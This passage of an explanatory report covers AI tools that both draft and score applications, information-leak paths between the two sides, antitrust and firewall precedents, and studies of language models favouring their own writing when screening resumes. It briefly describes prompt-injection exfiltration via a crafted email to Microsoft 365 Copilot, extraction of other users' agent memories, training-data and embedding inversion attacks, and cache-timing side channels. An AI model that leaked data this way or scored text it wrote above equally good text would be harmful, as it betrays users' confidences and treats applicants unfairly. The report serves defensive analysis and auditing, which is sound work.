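# AI systems that help both applicants and the evaluators who judge them

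## How one AI provider comes to help both applicants and evaluators

Many decisions about people rest on something they have written, such as a job application, project proposal, admissions essay or research paper. AI systems now draft and polish these documents for applicants, and summarise, score or rank them for evaluators, the people or organisations that decide. Often the same company provides both kinds of help, sometimes with the same underlying model.

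Upwork, an American online marketplace where businesses ("clients") hire freelancers, runs an assistant of this kind named Uma. It launched Uma on 30 April 2024 with features for both sides (Upwork, 2024). Best Match insights showed clients the proposals, reviews and skills that best fit a job post, while Proposal Tips suggested skills for freelancers to mention. *Achieve Hire Intelligence* (2024), Upwork's launch page, says Uma would help users "evaluate and write proposals".

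On 16 October, Upwork (2024) announced that it was expanding both roles. Uma would write whole proposal drafts for freelancers, using "custom AI models trained on winning proposals", and would evaluate the proposals clients received and compare the candidates side by side. Bottoms (2025), the head of Upwork's marketplace business, wrote in *Upwork Updates Summer 2025* that both functions were open to all clients and freelancers by 23 July 2025. However, Upwork tells freelancers on an undated help page that not all of them can get generated proposals.

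The July 2025 update also introduced interviews, at first in a test version. Clients who opt in write questions or accept Uma's suggestions, and Uma asks every freelancer who applies to answer them on video, which usually takes five to ten minutes. According to Upwork's client guide, *Use instant interviews*, the client receives a recording, a transcript, a summary and a rating of great, good or fair. In its instructions to freelancers, Upwork explains that Uma evaluates how well the experience they describe matches the job post, and that they can't retake the interview after submitting the proposal. Clients can still read every proposal and hire whomever they like. In May 2026, Upwork extended Uma's automatic shortlisting to clients on its Basic plan (Upwork, 2026).

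A freelancer can therefore ask Uma to draft a cover letter, and the client can ask Uma to compare it with the other applicants' letters. The overlap is smaller when the client requires an interview, because the interview replaces the cover letter and freelancers have to speak for themselves.

### What the two sides want

An evaluation is contested when the applicant wants a favourable verdict, the evaluator wants an accurate one, and each has information the other wants. In hiring, for example, a freelancer knows which parts of the job they have never done and the lowest fee they would take, while the client knows the real budget and which of the listed requirements matter. When a writer asks a friend for blunt comments on a draft, the evaluation is not contested, since both want the comments to be right.

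An applicant benefits from a higher score regardless of their true quality for the job, while the evaluator benefits from a score close to that quality. Their interests align when a good applicant has undersold their experience, because raising the score also makes it more accurate. Once the score matches the applicant's true quality, further polish helps only the applicant. Evaluators ask for applications because nobody observes that quality directly, so a drafting tool usually cannot determine which situation it is in.

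In law and economics, a principal is the person for whom work is done, and an agent is the one who does it. Principals tend to hire agents who know more than they do or have more time, which also makes the agents hard to supervise. Software companies use "AI agent" differently, to mean a program that carries out a task in several steps without fresh instructions at each one. Bottoms uses this sense when he calls Uma a "work agent". The freelancer is in the principal's position when Uma drafts a proposal, and the client is in that position when Uma rates an interview. A program cannot owe loyalty to anyone, so any duty to either of them falls on Upwork, which designs and runs Uma.

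That gives Upwork a conflict of interest, a situation with a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment on a matter they have a duty to handle well. The secondary interest may be money or a duty to someone else. A judge whose sister is a party to a case has a conflict even if she rules correctly. A conflict is not evidence of misconduct, but it is a good reason to ask what a company does to reduce the risk. Upwork also has an interest of its own, because it sells subscriptions to both freelancers and clients.

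### How a model writes, and how it scores

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to estimate which token, a word or part of a word, comes next. To draft a proposal, it takes in a prompt with the job post, the freelancer's profile and an instruction, and computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the draft is complete. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, shifts those probabilities, making some phrasings more likely.

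Upwork's drafting tool is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, according to Meta's *How Upwork helps freelancers win more work with Llama* (2025). Llama 3.1 70B is a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which other companies can download and modify. Upwork adapted it with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The adapted model replaces a large parameter matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than *W*. One copy of the base model can then serve many tasks, with a different add-on for each. Upwork built separate services this way for reviewing profiles, analysing jobs, giving feedback and generating proposals.

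Scoring can use the same procedure as writing. The prompt now contains a rubric, meaning a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark, followed by the job post, the application and a request for a mark. The mark is simply the next thing the model writes. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.2 to a 5. A developer can take the likeliest mark, which is 4, or the average weighted by probability:

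0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.9

Other designs have the model write out its reasons before giving a score, or give it two applications and ask which is better. In each design, the model works from the text it receives, so it cannot check whether the applicant can do the job unless the developer connects it to other records. Rewording an application may change its score even if every fact stays the same. Nothing in the procedure stops a model from scoring text it wrote itself, which raises the possibility of self-preference, a tendency to rate such text above equally good text from another source.

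This is a common method, not a description of how Uma works. Upwork advertises on its product page that Uma "scores every interview", but it doesn't explain there or in the client guide how Uma rates an answer as great, good or fair.

### Three degrees of sharing

People who speak of "the same AI on both sides" may mean a shared company, a shared model or shared data. The risks differ.

LinkedIn offers AI products to both applicants and recruiters. In June 2026 it was rolling out Premium Apply Assistant, which fills in application forms and drafts introductory letters for paying members. Recruiters do not see whether AI helped, according to a LinkedIn statement quoted by Social Media Today. Those recruiters may themselves be using Hiring Assistant 2, announced on 1 October 2026, which rates applicants by how well they match a role. More than 20,000 companies use LinkedIn's hiring agents.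 LinkedIn reports that applicants with a top rating are 2.6 times more likely to get an interview than those with a lower one. This could mean that the ratings are good or merely that recruiters follow them.

LinkedIn's announcement does not specify whether the two products use the same model or share data. Even if they shared neither, LinkedIn would still have a conflict of interest, because it offers to help one customer make a good impression and another judge soundly. When one company holds both sides' records, private information can also pass between them, but only if someone permits it or makes a mistake. Common ownership does not necessarily lead to self-preference, because if a company drafts with one model and scores with an unrelated one, the scoring model has no text of its own to favour.

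A shared model is one underlying model that both applicants and evaluators use, possibly through unrelated companies. For example, a student might polish an essay in ChatGPT, and the university's marking software, made by another firm, might send the essay to the same OpenAI model. The same could happen in hiring through Upwork, which launched a server in August 2026 that lets outside AI tools operate its marketplace. On the company's third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Hayden Brown said that clients can draft job posts and search for freelancers from inside tools "like Claude or ChatGPT", and that freelancers can submit proposals from the AI tools they prefer (Upwork, 2026). A client and a freelancer who both use Claude could therefore rely on the same model for the same job, though Brown's remarks don't show how often this happens.

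Both users in such a case work with the same fixed parameters, and neither can see the other's conversation. If those parameters favour certain phrases or structures, they can affect both what the model writes and what it rewards, even if no data passes between the users. The applicant can also try out drafts on the model that will later grade them, much as students could once pay for WriteCheck, a checking service from the company whose plagiarism detector their teachers used. If many evaluators rely on one model, an applicant whom it misjudges may meet the same error with each of them. The conflict of interest is weaker here than at LinkedIn, because the marking firm has promised the student nothing and OpenAI would not ordinarily know that the two requests concern one essay.

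Upwork shows that it can be hard to tell whether two tools use one model or two. It drafts proposals with Llama, and it names OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as technology partners without saying which model does which task. The scoring model may be a different one. But Meta reports that Upwork planned to use its system of add-ons for new tools serving businesses as well as freelancers. If a drafting add-on and a scoring add-on ran on the same Llama base, they would be two models in name but share nearly all their parameters.

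The closest form of sharing is a single system with common memory or data. If an assistant kept one memory for everybody, it could use a freelancer's admission of inexperience when it advised the client. Upwork tells freelancers that clients cannot view their messages with Uma, which rules out the simplest version of this, although Upwork staff may view them to handle a dispute. Information can also be shared less directly, through training. Upwork trains its models on the messages and work that a client and a freelancer exchange only if both have opted in. Opting out later does not withdraw what someone has already shared, and nobody can opt out of training for fraud detection.

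Pooled data can carry information from evaluators to applicants even when no individual record passes between them. A model trained on winning proposals learns from what past clients chose, so its help to the next applicant reflects some of those clients' preferences. How far this applies to Uma is uncertain, because accounts of its training differ. According to Meta, screenwriters and copywriters from the platform wrote examples, which Upwork then used to generate synthetic training text. The accounts may describe different versions of Uma. If Uma was trained as Meta describes, less information about clients' choices would reach freelancers.

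### The case for serving both sides

Evaluators and applicants both have good reasons to want help. LinkedIn reports that applications per applicant are 30% above their pre-pandemic level and global hiring is 30% below, so evaluators have more applications to read for each opening and each applicant has a lower chance of being hired. A provider that serves both groups can spread the cost of building and running its tools across them. Meta reports that Upwork's move to open models cut its cost per token by 19.25% compared with proprietary ones, but that saving comes from the choice of model, and a company that served only freelancers could get it too.

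Help with writing is easier to justify, at least where the job is not a writing job. A capable programmer with clumsy English sends a letter that hides their ability, and a better draft lets the client judge them more accurately. Meta makes a similar argument for newcomers, who have had little practice at pitching their services. Uma can work from a freelancer's own draft. Upwork's *How To Create a Proposal That Wins Jobs* explains that it can also build a letter from the freelancer's answers to questions, so the letter at least starts with facts the freelancer supplied. Bottoms argues that the interviews help people in distant time zones, who no longer have to meet a client in the middle of the night. The interviews are less helpful to people who speak little English, since Upwork accepts interviews only in English.

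A separate provider could supply drafting help just as well. Of the benefits, better matching depends most on serving both sides, because a company that knows what clients ask for and what freelancers have done can direct them to each other and prevent some wasted applications. Bottoms reports that high-value jobs from new clients fill at an 8% higher rate since Uma's launch, and that clients post jobs more than 70% faster. These are the company's own before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so other changes to the marketplace may account for part of the gain. They also cover all of Uma's features together, so help with job posts alone might have produced the improvement. Users' reports are less favourable. Eurofound (2025), the European Union agency that studies working conditions, noted that many found Uma generic and lacking in real insight because it did not draw on live platform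 data.

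## How private information can pass from one side to the other

A provider that serves both applicants and evaluators can match them better, but only by using records from both. Those records include facts that each side would rather keep from the other.

| Private fact | Whose it is | What the other side could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak points | Applicant | Reject the applicant early, or aim the interview at the gaps |
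| Earlier drafts | Applicant | See what the applicant cut or toned down |
| Lowest acceptable pay | Applicant | Offer slightly more than that |
| Rubric | Evaluator | Write to the criteria without meeting them |
| Cut-off score | Evaluator | Revise until the application just passes |
| Highest offer | Evaluator | Hold out for nearly all of it |

Some private information deserves more protection than the rest. Many teachers, for example, hand out the rubric in advance because they want students to write to it. An applicant has good reason to keep quiet about the lowest salary they would take, and much less reason to hide a revoked nursing licence. Confidentiality covers what applicants tell an assistant to get help, but it doesn't entitle them to put false statements in the application.

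### What a leaked salary floor costs

Suppose an applicant would accept a job for 70,000 a year and the employer would pay up to 90,000. Any salary in between leaves both better off than no deal, and an even split gives 80,000. If the employer learns the applicant's minimum, it can offer 71,000. The applicant still accepts, because 71,000 is better than no deal, but earns 9,000 a year less than with an even split. If the applicant learns the employer's maximum instead, they can hold out for 89,000, and the employer pays 9,000 a year more.

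The even split is only a benchmark, since real bargainers may settle anywhere in the range. But the example shows why such a leak is hard to notice. The job gets filled at a salary both sides accepted, and the applicant can't tell a leak from a stingy employer. An assistant that has read the applicant's floor can also advise the employer to open at 71,000 and cite market conditions, and a filter that searches its replies for "70,000" would miss this.

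A provider that knows both numbers could also spare the two sides pointless interviews by telling them only whether their ranges overlap. This is safe if each side commits to one figure beforehand. If the employer can change its figure and ask again, each answer can halve the range in which the applicant's floor could lie. An employer who at first knows only that the floor is between 60,000 and 100,000 can narrow it to a range of 625 (40,000 / 2⁶) with six answers.

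### Six paths

Stored conversations are the most direct path. They contain everything the applicant types or uploads while getting help, including abandoned drafts. This information reaches the evaluator's side if the evaluator's product can read the same database, for instance because a developer let the screening tool look up "everything on this candidate" and forgot that this includes coaching chats. Developers can block this by using separate databases and checking permissions on every lookup, with access denied by default. Deleting conversations early limits what a failed check can expose.

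Such checks do fail. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a system that uses a Paradox.ai chatbot to screen applicants for McDonald's restaurants. They got in through an old test account whose username and password were both "123456". They could then open other applicants' records and chats, up to 64 million in all, by changing a number in a request. Paradox.ai said that no other outsider had used the account. A missing permission check like this one would just as easily expose applicants' records to an evaluator.

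Many assistants also save facts about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. Providers normally tie this memory to one account, so it can carry information from an applicant to an evaluator only when one account serves both roles, as with a freelancer who also hires subcontractors. Information can also reach an evaluator when an employee prepares for an internal promotion on the company's own subscription, because business versions often let the customer's administrators export conversations.

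The risk is greater when all of an agent's users share one memory. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, attacked two such agents, one for medical records and one for online shopping. By sending carefully worded requests, they got the agents to reveal what earlier users had asked. The remedy is a separate memory for each person and each role, which the user can inspect and erase.

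Training on past outcomes passes information more slowly and is harder to trace. A model trained on old applications and records of who was hired may reproduce some of that text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) describes how about $200 of queries to ChatGPT recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that the model had memorised word for word. Models memorise text more readily when it occurs many times in the training data, so a rubric that an employer pastes into thousands of requests is more exposed than a salary floor that an applicant mentions once.

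The likelier output is a pattern, as with a model trained on winning proposals. If the records come from a single employer, the model may learn roughly where that employer draws the line. Leaving the records out of training prevents this. A provider that wants to use them anyway can apply differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. In its simplest form, a training procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

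P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A small ε means strong protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one applicant's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. But the guarantee weakens when many records belong to the same party. For an employer with 50 records, the bound becomes e^(50 × 0.1), or about 148, which is almost no protection. To protect information about the employer's habits, the provider would have to treat all 50 records as one, and the extra noise this requires would make the model less useful.

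A shared search index can leak a document within seconds of someone adding it. Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering a question. The software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and adds the passages closest to the user's question to the model's prompt. If a foundation keeps its public guidance for applicants and its reviewers' rubric in one index, and an applicant asks what makes a budget convincing, the search may well return the rubric because it covers almost exactly that question.

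The software should check permissions before it searches, or search a separate index for each side. Instructing the model to keep the rubric confidential is much weaker protection, because the rubric is already in the prompt and a persistent user may get the model to repeat it. Storing only the embeddings doesn't help much either. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings.

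Private information can also leak if an applicant's documents contain instructions to the model. In June 2025 the security group Aim Labs showed that one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data from the recipient's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw. A screening model that reads strangers' applications alongside the employer's confidential notes faces a similar risk, so its designers should give it as few of those notes as possible and no way to send messages.

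The fifth path is the timing of replies. Services save computation by keeping a cache, a temporary store of work done on recent prompts, so they answer faster when a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one. If different customers share a cache, the speed of a reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) reports caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers notified them. An observer can learn only whether someone recently sent text the observer has already guessed, so timing is a poor way to discover a rubric or a salary floor.

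A separate cache for each customer blocks this path between unrelated companies, but not necessarily between the clients and freelancers of one marketplace. If the marketplace sends both groups' requests through one business account, the model's maker sees a single customer, and the marketplace has to separate the groups itself. Most of the model makers' other protections have the same limit.

Finally, staff such as support workers, analysts and engineers may have access to both products, and they can pass on what they read through a remark to a customer, a report or a design decision. Providers can limit this by giving each employee access to one side only and recording every lookup and the reason for it. A written policy is not enough. Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own competing products, but Mattioli (2020) reported in *The Wall Street Journal*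 that employees had done so anyway, sometimes by asking an analyst for the figures. Some used "aggregated" data that hid very little. In one report on a car-boot organiser, a single seller accounted for 99.95% of the sales. Amazon said that such use would violate its policy and opened an investigation. In December 2022 it made a binding commitment to the European Commission not to use sellers' non-public data in its own retail business.

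### What the model makers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all distinguish between consumers and business customers. Providers revise their terms often, so the dates matter.

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that businesses send through its programming interface unless they opt in. By default, it keeps this data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. It may train on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opts out. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 and now asks Claude users whether it may train on their conversations. It keeps the conversations for up to five years if they agree, and normally for 30 days if they don't. The change does not apply to its business customers. Google's 2025 terms for developers who use its Gemini models allow it to use content from the unpaid service to improve its products, and human reviewers may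 read that content. Google promises not to use prompts or responses from the paid service to improve its products.

An applicant who drafts a letter on a free account may have weaker privacy protection than the employer who screens it on a paid one, and is less likely to have read the terms. Courts can also override a deletion schedule. For several months in 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI required the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

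These promises mainly cover training by the company that makes the model. They cover little of what the hiring platform or essay-marking firm that builds a product on it does with the data. That firm decides which conversations to store, who can search them and whether an evaluator's assistant can read an applicant's file. A platform can truthfully advertise that its model supplier never trains on customer data even if its own database is open to both applicants and evaluators.

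### Google's advertising business

Online advertising is the most thoroughly litigated example of one company serving both sides. When a page loads, software auctions its advertising space in a fraction of a second. Google supplied the tool many advertisers used to bid (AdWords, now Google Ads), the exchange that ran the auction (AdX) and the ad server that website publishers used to manage their space (DFP). In a 2016 email that became evidence in court, a Google employee compared this to Goldman Sachs or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

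In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal district court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and tied its two products together. She rejected a third claim, about tools for advertisers. Her findings covered several policies that favoured Google's exchange, one of which, Last Look, depended on information.

Last Look relied on bids that publishers had begun to collect from rival exchanges before asking Google for one. Publishers entered the best of these bids in their ad server, a Google product, which passed it to Google's exchange, AdX, as the price to beat. Suppose a rival had bid $3.00 and a buyer on AdX would have paid up to $5.00. In a sealed auction, that buyer might have offered $4.00 to be fairly sure of winning. With Last Look, $3.01 was enough. The rival could not see AdX's bids in this way. The publisher,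 whose own software had supplied the information, could lose the difference, much as the applicant in the salary example loses 9,000 to an employer who knows the floor. Google dropped Last Look in 2019 and committed in *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* not to use it again for this kind of advertising.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX and, later, its ad server. Government lawyers argued that Google could manipulate the algorithms behind the technology if it still owned it (So, 2026, *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*). On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order a sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

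She relied on rules of conduct instead. Google must connect its exchange and its ad server to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and AdX must submit real-time bids to competing ad servers, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The court also ordered data sharing and barred Google from bidding in ways that favour its own products. Google had agreed during the remedies phase to disclose how its auctions work. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years; the government had asked for fifteen.

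Montoya (2026) criticises this outcome in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. The government had presented evidence that Google repeatedly replaced one way of favouring itself with another, and that it had violated orders from competition authorities abroad. By Montoya's account, Brinkema gave this evidence little weight and reasoned that courts do not order a breakup to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. She also exempted DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, from the data-sharing rules. Rijo (2026), in *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*, reported an argument by Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' association Digital Content Next, that auction data mattered more to Google than revenue from display advertising. If Kint is right, much depends on how closely the monitor can track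 that data inside the company.

That was still unsettled in early October. The two sides had submitted competing drafts of the final judgment and disagreed about the monitor's powers and access to data (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The government has also not ruled out appealing the court's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

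Many of these remedies give information to everyone instead of putting up a barrier. If rivals can get the same data as Google's own products, that data gives Google less of an advantage. A parallel in hiring is the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into law by June 2026. Employers must tell applicants the starting salary or its range in time for an informed negotiation, and they may not ask what applicants earned before. Disclosure suits the employer's pay range and perhaps the rubric, but an applicant's weak points and lowest acceptable salary need a barrier.

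### UnitedHealth and the promise of a firewall

An information barrier, often called a firewall, is a set of rules and technical controls that stop one part of an organisation from seeing another part's information. A federal court in Washington, D.C. considered how far to trust such a barrier in *United States v. UnitedHealth Group* (2022).

UnitedHealth owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest health insurer in the United States, and Optum, which sells data and other services to the health sector, including rival insurers. It wanted to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse for medical claims, a network that carries bills from doctors and hospitals to insurers, so it handled the claims of UnitedHealthcare's competitors. The Justice Department, New York and Minnesota sued to stop the purchase. They argued, among other things, that UnitedHealth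 could study its rivals' claims to work out how they designed their plans and what they paid for treatment, and that rivals who expected to be copied would put less effort into new ideas.

Judge Carl Nichols accepted that the data was sensitive and that UnitedHealth would gain access to it, but he concluded that the company was unlikely to misuse it. Optum earned a great deal from insurers that competed with UnitedHealthcare, and it would lose their business if they caught it passing on their data. UnitedHealth already had firewalls and contracts that prohibited this. Optum had held rivals' data for years, and the government had not shown any misuse. No witness from a rival insurer testified that their company would innovate less after the merger. Nichols ordered the sale of ClaimsXten, a Change product that competed directly with one of Optum's, and let the rest of the deal proceed. The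 government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2023.

The reasoning is sensible for Optum, but it only partly applies to AI providers. A shared provider also has a reputation to lose, and employers could leave if they found that it was passing on their salary ceilings. However, Optum's customers were large insurers with lawyers, negotiated contracts and a good idea of what their data was worth. A job seeker who pays a small monthly fee, or nothing, has none of these. The lack of known misuse is also weaker evidence when misuse is hard to detect, as it is when the only sign is a low offer.

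In February 2024, criminals broke into Change's systems through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check in addition to the password. The attack affected about 190 million people. A firewall between two divisions isn't designed to stop outsiders, and they can steal more when a company keeps both sides' records in one place.

### What a credible barrier needs

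The provider should first store applicants' conversations and evaluators' files in separate databases with different encryption keys, and separate the memories, search indexes and caches built from them. No employee or automated process should have credentials for both. Some exceptions are unavoidable, since fraud investigators may need to see both sides of a dispute. The provider should name those investigators and keep them away from sales and product design.

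Every access should leave a log entry that staff cannot alter, showing who or what read the record, when and for what purpose. For AI systems, the entry must also include the passages that the search software placed in the model's prompt. An auditor needs the full prompt because the final answer may not reveal what the model read. For example, the advice to open at 71,000 does not show whether the prompt included the floor.

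Outside auditors then need the right to read the logs and run tests. In one simple test, the auditor plants false secrets by creating pairs of fictitious applicants with identical applications, telling the writing assistant that one would accept 70,000 and the other 85,000, and comparing the offers that the evaluator's tool recommends. If the barrier works, the two groups of recommendations should differ only by chance. This test detects leaks that leave no obvious trace. It also detects some leaks that occur through training, if the auditor repeats it after the model has been retrained. Judging by the Google remedies, the auditor's powers should be settled in advance, because a company has a strong incentive to dispute them later.

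Penalties for leaks must be larger when leaks are harder to detect. Suppose a provider earns 900 from each leaked salary floor, a tenth of what the employer saves in a year. If outsiders catch one leak in a hundred, the penalty for each leak caught must exceed 900 / 0.01 = 90,000 to make leaking unprofitable. If logs and audits raise the detection rate to one in ten, the penalty must exceed only 9,000. It might be a fine, a payment to the applicant or the loss of evaluators' business, which Nichols strongly emphasized. Losing evaluators' business works poorly as a penalty when the evaluators benefit from the leak.

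Even a perfect barrier does not change the habits of a shared model, because the developer fixed the parameters behind both the draft and the score before either conversation began. Suppose a model tends to open letters with a numerical achievement and, when it grades, gives an extra half mark to letters that open that way. Applicants who use it gain half a mark, although no record has moved and no employee has seen anything. The logs would show no leak, and the test with planted secrets would find nothing, because it detects only differences that depend on a private fact.

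The same would be true if the provider split into two unrelated companies that both licensed this model. Preventing the problem would require changing the model or how evaluators use it. The size of the problem depends on how strongly real models favor their own writing.

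## Whether models favour applications they wrote themselves

A screening model may rate its own text highly simply because the text is good. To show self-preference, researchers have to compare applications that describe the same person equally well and differ only in who or what wrote them.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran what they describe as the first such test in hiring. They took 2,245 resumes from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed the summary at the top of each resume and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. The same model then received the two summaries in random order and had to choose one candidate as stronger. It saw no job description and no other part of the resume.

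The researchers repeated this with nine models, three from OpenAI and six that anyone can download. Newer models have replaced them, so the results are better evidence that self-preference can occur than of how strong it is today.

### What the percentages measure

Xu and colleagues define bias in two ways. The first, statistical parity, is the probability that the model chooses a summary it wrote, minus the probability that it chooses one from another source:

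P(chosen | own) − P(chosen | other)

A model that picks its own summary in 90 of 100 pairs has a bias of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or 80%. If its summaries really are better, though, some of that is sound judgment. The second measure, equal opportunity, therefore counts only the summaries that a human judge would prefer:

P(chosen | own, better) − P(chosen | other, better)

Suppose people prefer the model's summary in 60 pairs and the applicant's in the other 40. If the model agrees with them in 57 of the 60 and 8 of the 40, the bias is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A model that agreed with people at the same rate in both groups would score zero.

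Human judgments are expensive. The researchers paid 18 people to compare 30 pairs each, which is too few for precise estimates, so their main results come from a regression. It adjusts for measurable differences in wording, such as length, vocabulary, tone and overlap with the rest of the resume, and estimates a coefficient β for whether the model wrote the summary itself. When two summaries match on the measured features, the model picks its own with probability e^β / (1 + e^β). The bias is that probability minus the probability of picking the other summary:

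e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, which gives 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. The table shows the same conversion for all nine models. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which the model only revised the applicant's own summary.

| Model | β | Bias, new summary | Pairs won, new summary | Bias, revised summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.305 | 82% | 91% | 49% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 2.136 | 79% | 89% | 69% |
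| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.092 | 78% | 89% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.797 | 72% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.653 | 68% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.616 | 67% | 83% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.575 | 28% | 64% | 26% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.233 | 12% | 56% | 3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | −0.028 | −1% | 49% | −6% |

The first six models have a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other one, so a bias of 82% means that GPT-4o picks its own summary in about 91% of pairs, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The estimates have changed as the researchers revised their analysis. Xu and colleagues gave a range of 68% to 92% in a 2025 conference abstract.

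Adjusting for wording doesn't make the two summaries equally informative. In one example from the study, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4-turbo, which had read the whole resume, wrote that the same person spoke Twi, had high customer satisfaction ratings and held a degree from Ohio State University. A screening model that sees only the two summaries has good reason to choose the second, whoever wrote it.

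The revision experiment removes most of this problem because the models had to improve the wording of the applicant's summary without adding or removing facts. This is also closer to how a cautious applicant would use them. The resulting estimates of bias are fairer, and they are still large. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 49%, so its summaries still won about 74% of pairs. GPT-4-turbo's bias hardly changed. Across the six larger models, bias ranged from 47% to 69%.

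### When another model wrote the alternative

A model that prefers its own summary to a human one may favour its own writing specifically or AI writing in general. In the first case, applicants gain by using the same model as the evaluator, while in the second they gain by using any capable model.

Xu and colleagues therefore had three models choose between their own summaries and each other's. After adjusting for wording, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points and over LLaMA 3.3's by 16. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own by 18 points and showed no significant preference between its own and LLaMA's. LLaMA showed no significant preference in either comparison.

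DeepSeek's 12-point lead over GPT-4o looks like self-preference until one notices that GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries too. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, use a simple check that takes this into account. If two models judge the same pairs by the same standard, and one picks its own text 60% of the time, the other should pick its own 40% of the time. When the two figures add up to more than 100%, at least one model is favouring itself. Applied to the adjusted results from the resume study, the check gives:

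| Pair of models | First picks its own | Second picks its own | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 56.0% | 41.1% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 | 57.8% | 50.9% | 108.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 100.8% |

This is only a rough check because the researchers adjusted each model's choices separately, but it suggests modest self-preference between DeepSeek and LLaMA and little or none in the other two pairs. When the models only revised existing summaries, all three sums were between 101% and 107%. Most of the large bias against human summaries therefore seems to be a shared preference for AI writing among these models.

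In an August 2025 draft, Xu and colleagues used the human judgments to estimate DeepSeek's bias against LLaMA at 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −22% to 39%, which is too wide to establish whether DeepSeek is biased against LLaMA at all.

### What it could do to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting. They picked five applicants from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten entries. An unbiased model would choose two of each kind on average. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations with each of three screening models.

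They report that applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. But they give no formula for the percentage, which can mean quite different things.

In everyday English, "60% more likely" describes a ratio, which would mean that the model-written resumes took between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere the paper uses "bias" to mean a gap between two selection rates, and the chart of these results uses the same word. A gap of 60 points would mean that the model chose 70% of its own five resumes and 10% of the human ones, or 3.5 places against 0.5, and the full range would be 2.6 to 3.5 places. This reading fits the paper's usage best. The figure could also be a gap between the two groups' shares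 of the four places, which gives 2.5 to 3.2. Under all three readings, the model-written resumes took more than an equal share of two places, but the excess could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5 places.

The simulation also fixes the share of applicants who write with the screening model at half. If none or all of them did, the model's preference for its own writing could not give any applicant an advantage over another.

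### Newer models and complete applications

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2 November 2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. They used newer models, and cover letters instead of summaries. Eleven models each wrote a letter for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of the models also screened applications. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop, and only wrote letters.

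The screening models marked the resume alone, the letter alone, and both together, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model marked everything four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. Because a candidate's resume stays the same while the letter changes, any consistent difference between that candidate's eleven marks must come from the letter.

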